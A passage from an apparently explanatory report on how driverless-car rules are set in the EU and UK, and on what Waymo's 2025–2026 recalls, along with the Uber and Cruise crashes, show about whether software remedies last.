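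These rules still limit most driverless vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the limit in March, but only for cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. These cars must stop for the "smallest relevant object" in places such as ramps and behind curves. The manufacturer specifies that object, so an assessor should check whether it is as small as a crawling child.

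Britain has not yet finalised its standard. According to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a statement of safety principles, which the transport secretary must consider when authorising vehicles and use to assess the fleet every year. The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* reports that, as of October, the government still had to analyse the responses and Parliament still had to approve the final text.

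The UK's draft safety principles ask for automated vehicles to be as safe as a careful and competent human driver, and describe behaviours instead of setting numerical targets. National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* adds that data for comparisons with human drivers should be sufficiently representative of Great Britain. The same should apply to the road frequencies used in importance sampling, since an estimate based on another country's weather or clothing could be wrong.

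The rules set no numerical limit on the failure rate, so developers have to derive one and defend it. If careful drivers fail to brake for a pedestrian with reflective strips in 1 of 50,000 encounters, a limit of 1 in 10,000 is too lenient to hold the system to the same standard. Showing that the system meets a limit of 1 in 50,000 takes 150,000 encounters without a failure, rather than the 30,000 needed for 1 in 10,000.

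## What investigations and recalls show about remedies

Tests before release can only estimate how well a fix will work. After release, every trip tests the fix further, and in the United States some of the results become public. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must notify NHTSA even if it has already repaired them all. This formal notice is called a recall. Waymo owns its robotaxis and updates their software itself, so a recall does not by itself take any of them off the road.

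Waymo writes these notices, and it left the field for the cause of the defect blank in its reports on school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction zones. The reports describe what the cars did and what the new software changes, so any statement about the type of insufficiency is an inference from those descriptions.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's robotaxis began using freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News. The first reported cases of them entering construction zones came five months later. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo states that one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learn of closures and respond to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay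 Area drove between the cones that closed off the next lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June.

The recorded defect is that a car may enter a freeway construction zone and drive through it at speed. Waymo attributes this to the car giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the zone, or both. The first would be a planning insufficiency and the second a perception insufficiency. According to the report, the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs. For the Bay Area, the report repeats both reasons but does not give the number of cars each applies to or identify the other hazards.

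The software remedy addressed both. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and made the car slow down whenever it detects that it may be in one. Slowing down can reduce harm even if the other two changes fail. A car that responds after half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 85 metres to stop from 65 mph, but only 16 metres from 25 mph. Waymo also changed how it identifies planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car inside a closure.

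Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. Some press reports date the return to freeways to July. The recall report contains no test results for the new software.

In the autumn, cars entered closed lanes again. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three drove into a construction zone on 5 November. The next day, a car in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. It briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

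On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) imposed the freeway ban mentioned earlier, calling Waymo's driverless cars an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in all its markets the same day. On 19 November it filed a new recall, covering 4,488 vehicles, because its cars had entered closed freeway lanes. The notice lists eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries in these 11 cases.

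Waymo had therefore tried three remedies, and cars entered closed lanes after each one:

| Remedy | Date in 2026 | Next reported entries |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway restrictions, then better awareness of closures | From 20 April | Seven cars on 18 May |
| Software update | 16–29 June | Eight from 1 October to 6 November |
| Operating limits to reduce exposure to closed lanes | 6 November | Three cars on 9 November |

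Waymo's third remedy lasted three days. Crews can close a lane at short notice, so Waymo may not always learn of a closure in time. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that Waymo tightened the limits again on 10 and 11 November. The company was still working on a final remedy on 30 November.

The June software may have appeared to work at first, since the new recall lists no entries in the 14 weeks between the return to freeways and 1 October. But this was weak evidence. A single closure can mislead several cars, so the 13 spring entries fell on only three dates. Freeway service had then been running for about six months, which makes one such date every nine weeks. If the software had changed nothing, the chance of 14 weeks without an entry would still have been

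e^(−14/9) = 21%

This assumes the cars' exposure to closures stayed the same. If they drove more on freeways in the summer, the quiet period would be somewhat better evidence.

The June recall concerns construction zones, while the November recall concerns closed lanes, and this change of wording suggests one reason why the problem returned. Police cars slowing traffic are not a construction zone, and there may be no cones or signs. If Waymo specified the June remedy for roadworks only, the requirement was too narrow, which would be a specification insufficiency. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the lanes that three cars entered on 9 November had cones marking them as closed for construction, which the June software was meant to handle. The new recall refers to "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling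 Its Vehicles*), so recognition probably remained part of the problem.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, during severe weather in San Antonio, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The flood swept it away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles because they may slow but not stop when they detect such water on faster roads.

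This looks like an error in planning or in its specification, because the perception software reported the danger and the planner responded too weakly. Perception may still have contributed, since a camera or lidar can register the water's surface without measuring its depth. If the car could not distinguish a deep flood from a large puddle, the planner had to act on an uncertain report. Stopping for every puddle on a fast road would cause rear-end collisions, so slowing down first is reasonable. But the car must then either establish that it can cross or stop before it reaches the water.

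Waymo restricted its service the same day as an interim measure, using weather rules and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads that might flood. Even so, CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. These may have been slower streets, which the recall did not cover, so the restriction may have worked on the roads it was meant for. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy and required an amended report.

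### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove past it while children could still be crossing.

Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars already had a rule against holding up priority vehicles such as buses when a software release dated 20 August changed how they predict what other road users intend to do. After the change, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to clear the road.

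The existing rule about priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour before, and the new prediction method may well have been better on average. The fault appeared only when the two were combined. This is a regression of the kind described earlier, and tests of prediction alone could easily have missed it. The planner's priorities were also in the wrong order, because remaining stopped should have taken precedence over making room.

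The first event that Waymo attributes to this defect occurred on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and all 3,067 affected cars received new software between 5 and 17 November. The new software keeps a car from prioritising clearing the way over waiting for the bus. There was no interim limit, and Waymo did not agree to the Austin school district's request to stop operating when school buses run.

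The defect explains only some of the violations. Waymo links 12 police citations to it, while the school districts of Austin and Atlanta had counted 26 violations by 5 December, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. Not every violation leads to a citation, so the defect could also have caused some of the other 14. But The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that Atlanta's count began in May, which was months before the faulty release.

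Violations also continued after the fix. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin's count rose from 20 in early December to 23 in late January. At least one of these later cases had a different cause, described in a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

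The car was right to remain stopped at first, but the answer from the person serving as a safeguard led it to leave. The November software could not have helped, because the car did not leave to make room for anyone. If the car itself detected flashing lights, a better specification might have required it to stay there despite the answer or to ask a second person. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

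NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 to find out whether the recall worked. Most of the incidents it knows of happened after Waymo installed the remedy, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

The clean record over eight months is better evidence than it may seem, because Waymo reported in January that its cars encountered school buses thousands of times a week. Schools close in summer, so the eight months include only about 24 school weeks. Assuming 2,000 encounters a week, that gives 48,000 encounters, and by the rule of three, a clean record over that many would put the violation rate below 1 in 16,000. However, the record counts only violations that a camera recorded and the police pursued. If the figures hold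 up, school-bus violations became rare only after several further changes following the recall.

### Hand signals

Waymo filed another recall on 19 November 2026, over how its cars behave at intersections where a police officer directs traffic. In May, a car correctly stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, and once the intersection looked clear, the car drove on and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. Tiền Phong reports that Waymo found the system did not keep following the officer's instruction while the officer was out of sight.

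Waymo knows of no other collision with this cause. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company completed the software update on 6 November. There has been little time since then to see whether the remedy lasts.

### Two older crashes and an open investigation

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the car's sensors had registered her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the class changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not detect that she was crossing. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. When it detected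 the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, a rule meant to prevent braking for false alarms delayed its response by one second.

The unstable classification is a perception insufficiency, while the missing provision for such pedestrians and the delay are specification insufficiencies. The safety driver, who should have braked, was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks among the contributing factors. Uber stopped its road tests, resumed them on a smaller scale with revised software in December 2018, and agreed to sell its self-driving business two years later.

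On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. They reported in January 2024 that the car had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and lost track of the woman, although one of its cameras still showed her legs.

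Pulling over after a minor collision is meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. Here it caused further injuries, because the software pulled the car over without determining where the pedestrian was. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that a car would stay stopped after such a crash, but its parent company, General Motors, gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024. Neither Uber's nor Cruise's remedy was tested over years of driverless service, so the best public evidence on whether remedies last comes from Waymo.

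NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD in poor visibility, described at the beginning, has not led to a remedy to evaluate. By July 2026, the investigation had reached the engineering analysis stage, which comes before NHTSA decides whether to ask for a recall.

### More planning errors than missed objects

In several of Waymo's recalls, the car had detected what mattered and then did the wrong thing:

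| Recall | What the car had detected | What it did | Likely insufficiency (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains and gates, 2025 | Sometimes nothing | Hit them at low speed | Perception |
| School buses, 2025 | The bus | Waited, then left too soon | Prediction and planning priorities |
| Flooded roads, 2026 | Water that might be too deep | Slowed but drove on | Planning or its specification |
| Construction zones, June 2026 | Not always the zone | Entered at speed | Perception and planning priorities |
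| Closed lanes, November 2026 | Not always the closure | Entered and drove on | Perception, perhaps too narrow a specification |
| Hand signals, 2026 | The officer's signal | Waited, then left too soon | Memory of an instruction, planning |

The recall over chains and gates is the clearest case of a perception failure. Waymo's software sometimes failed to detect thin barriers, which led to at least seven low-speed crashes between 2022 and 2024. Waymo updated the software in all 1,212 cars by the end of 2024, and none of the later recalls in the table concerns this problem.

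These few cases cannot establish how common planning errors are. A perception error that the planner compensates for never leads to a recall, and Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, so they probably miss fewer objects than a car with one type of sensor. But another sensor would have done little to fix the school bus problem, and more images of flooded roads might not have made the car stop. The photorealistic simulations by Seyam and colleagues described earlier also suggest that better detection is not enough, since the planner had detected the other vehicle in most of its crashes.

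The recalls also suggest that a narrow planning error is easier to repair than a failure to understand a situation. Engineers can write down a rule such as "Stay until the bus retracts its stop arm" and test it on recordings of earlier failures. A closed lane may have cones, a sign, a parked truck or a row of police cars, and developers have to prepare for closures that look unlike any in their data. This may be part of why the freeway problem came back after three remedies. Even the school-bus rule was not enough when the car accepted a wrong answer from a person.

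### A low average and a recurring failure

Waymo's overall safety record is good. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which Fortune reported in November, Waymo found that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) cites outside analyses of earlier data, by the website Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI, that also support Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers.

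Such an average can be correct even if a specific insufficiency keeps recurring. Suppose comparable human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles. Over 270 million miles they would have 1,080, and a fleet with 82% fewer would have about 194. Waymo reported 24 entries into freeway construction zones or closed lanes between April and November 2026. If 1 in 20 of these entries had led to an injury crash, the fleet would have had about one more injury crash, and the reduction would still be 82%.

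The actual entries add even less to the total, because Waymo reported no injuries in the 11 autumn cases and those cases came after the period that the analysis covers. Many of the 270 million miles also provide little evidence about freeways, since Waymo had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, four months before its freeway service opened in California. For a road crew working behind cones, the relevant figure is the share of closures that a car enters. The June recall report counts the failures but not the closures that cars passed correctly, so nobody can calculate this share from it.

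Crash counts can also make a system look worse than it is. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and estimates from a model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. A car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14 mph. The crash counts against Waymo, though the car may have reacted better than a person would have. NHTSA is also investigating whether the car was driving appropriately for a school at drop-off time, which is a question about its specification.

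Human drivers also make the mistakes described in these recalls. Five of them passed the same school bus in Austin on 12 January, four before the Waymo car did. Before deciding on the school-bus recall, Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass buses illegally, but the recall report does not give the rate. Unlike human drivers, however, the cars in a fleet share software and therefore its faults. The August 2025 release gave every car that received it the same tendency to set off too soon, and seven cars entered closed lanes in one area on a single day. A shared insufficiency can cause many failures before anyone identifies it, though a good remedy can also reach every car within days.

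Critics put more weight on the fact that the failures recur. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the Austin school district wrote that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended". GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports that San Francisco officials now believe the cars drive well in ordinary conditions and fail in unusual ones. It also quotes an Austin police officer who finds problems with robotaxis much harder to resolve than problems with human drivers. Injury statistics also leave out most of the disruption robotaxis cause when they stand still, as they did during the San Francisco power outage.

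Waymo called its two November recall filings "standard steps" in refining its technology as it expands, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. This is partly reasonable, because a company that reports defects readily will have more recalls than one that does not, and most of the problems behind its recalls caused no injuries. It is less convincing for closed lanes, where cars repeated the failure after Waymo had twice judged them ready to return to freeways.

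California's DMV will review the freeway ban once Waymo provides evidence that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. This condition concerns a specific insufficiency, so a lower crash rate for the whole fleet would not meet it.
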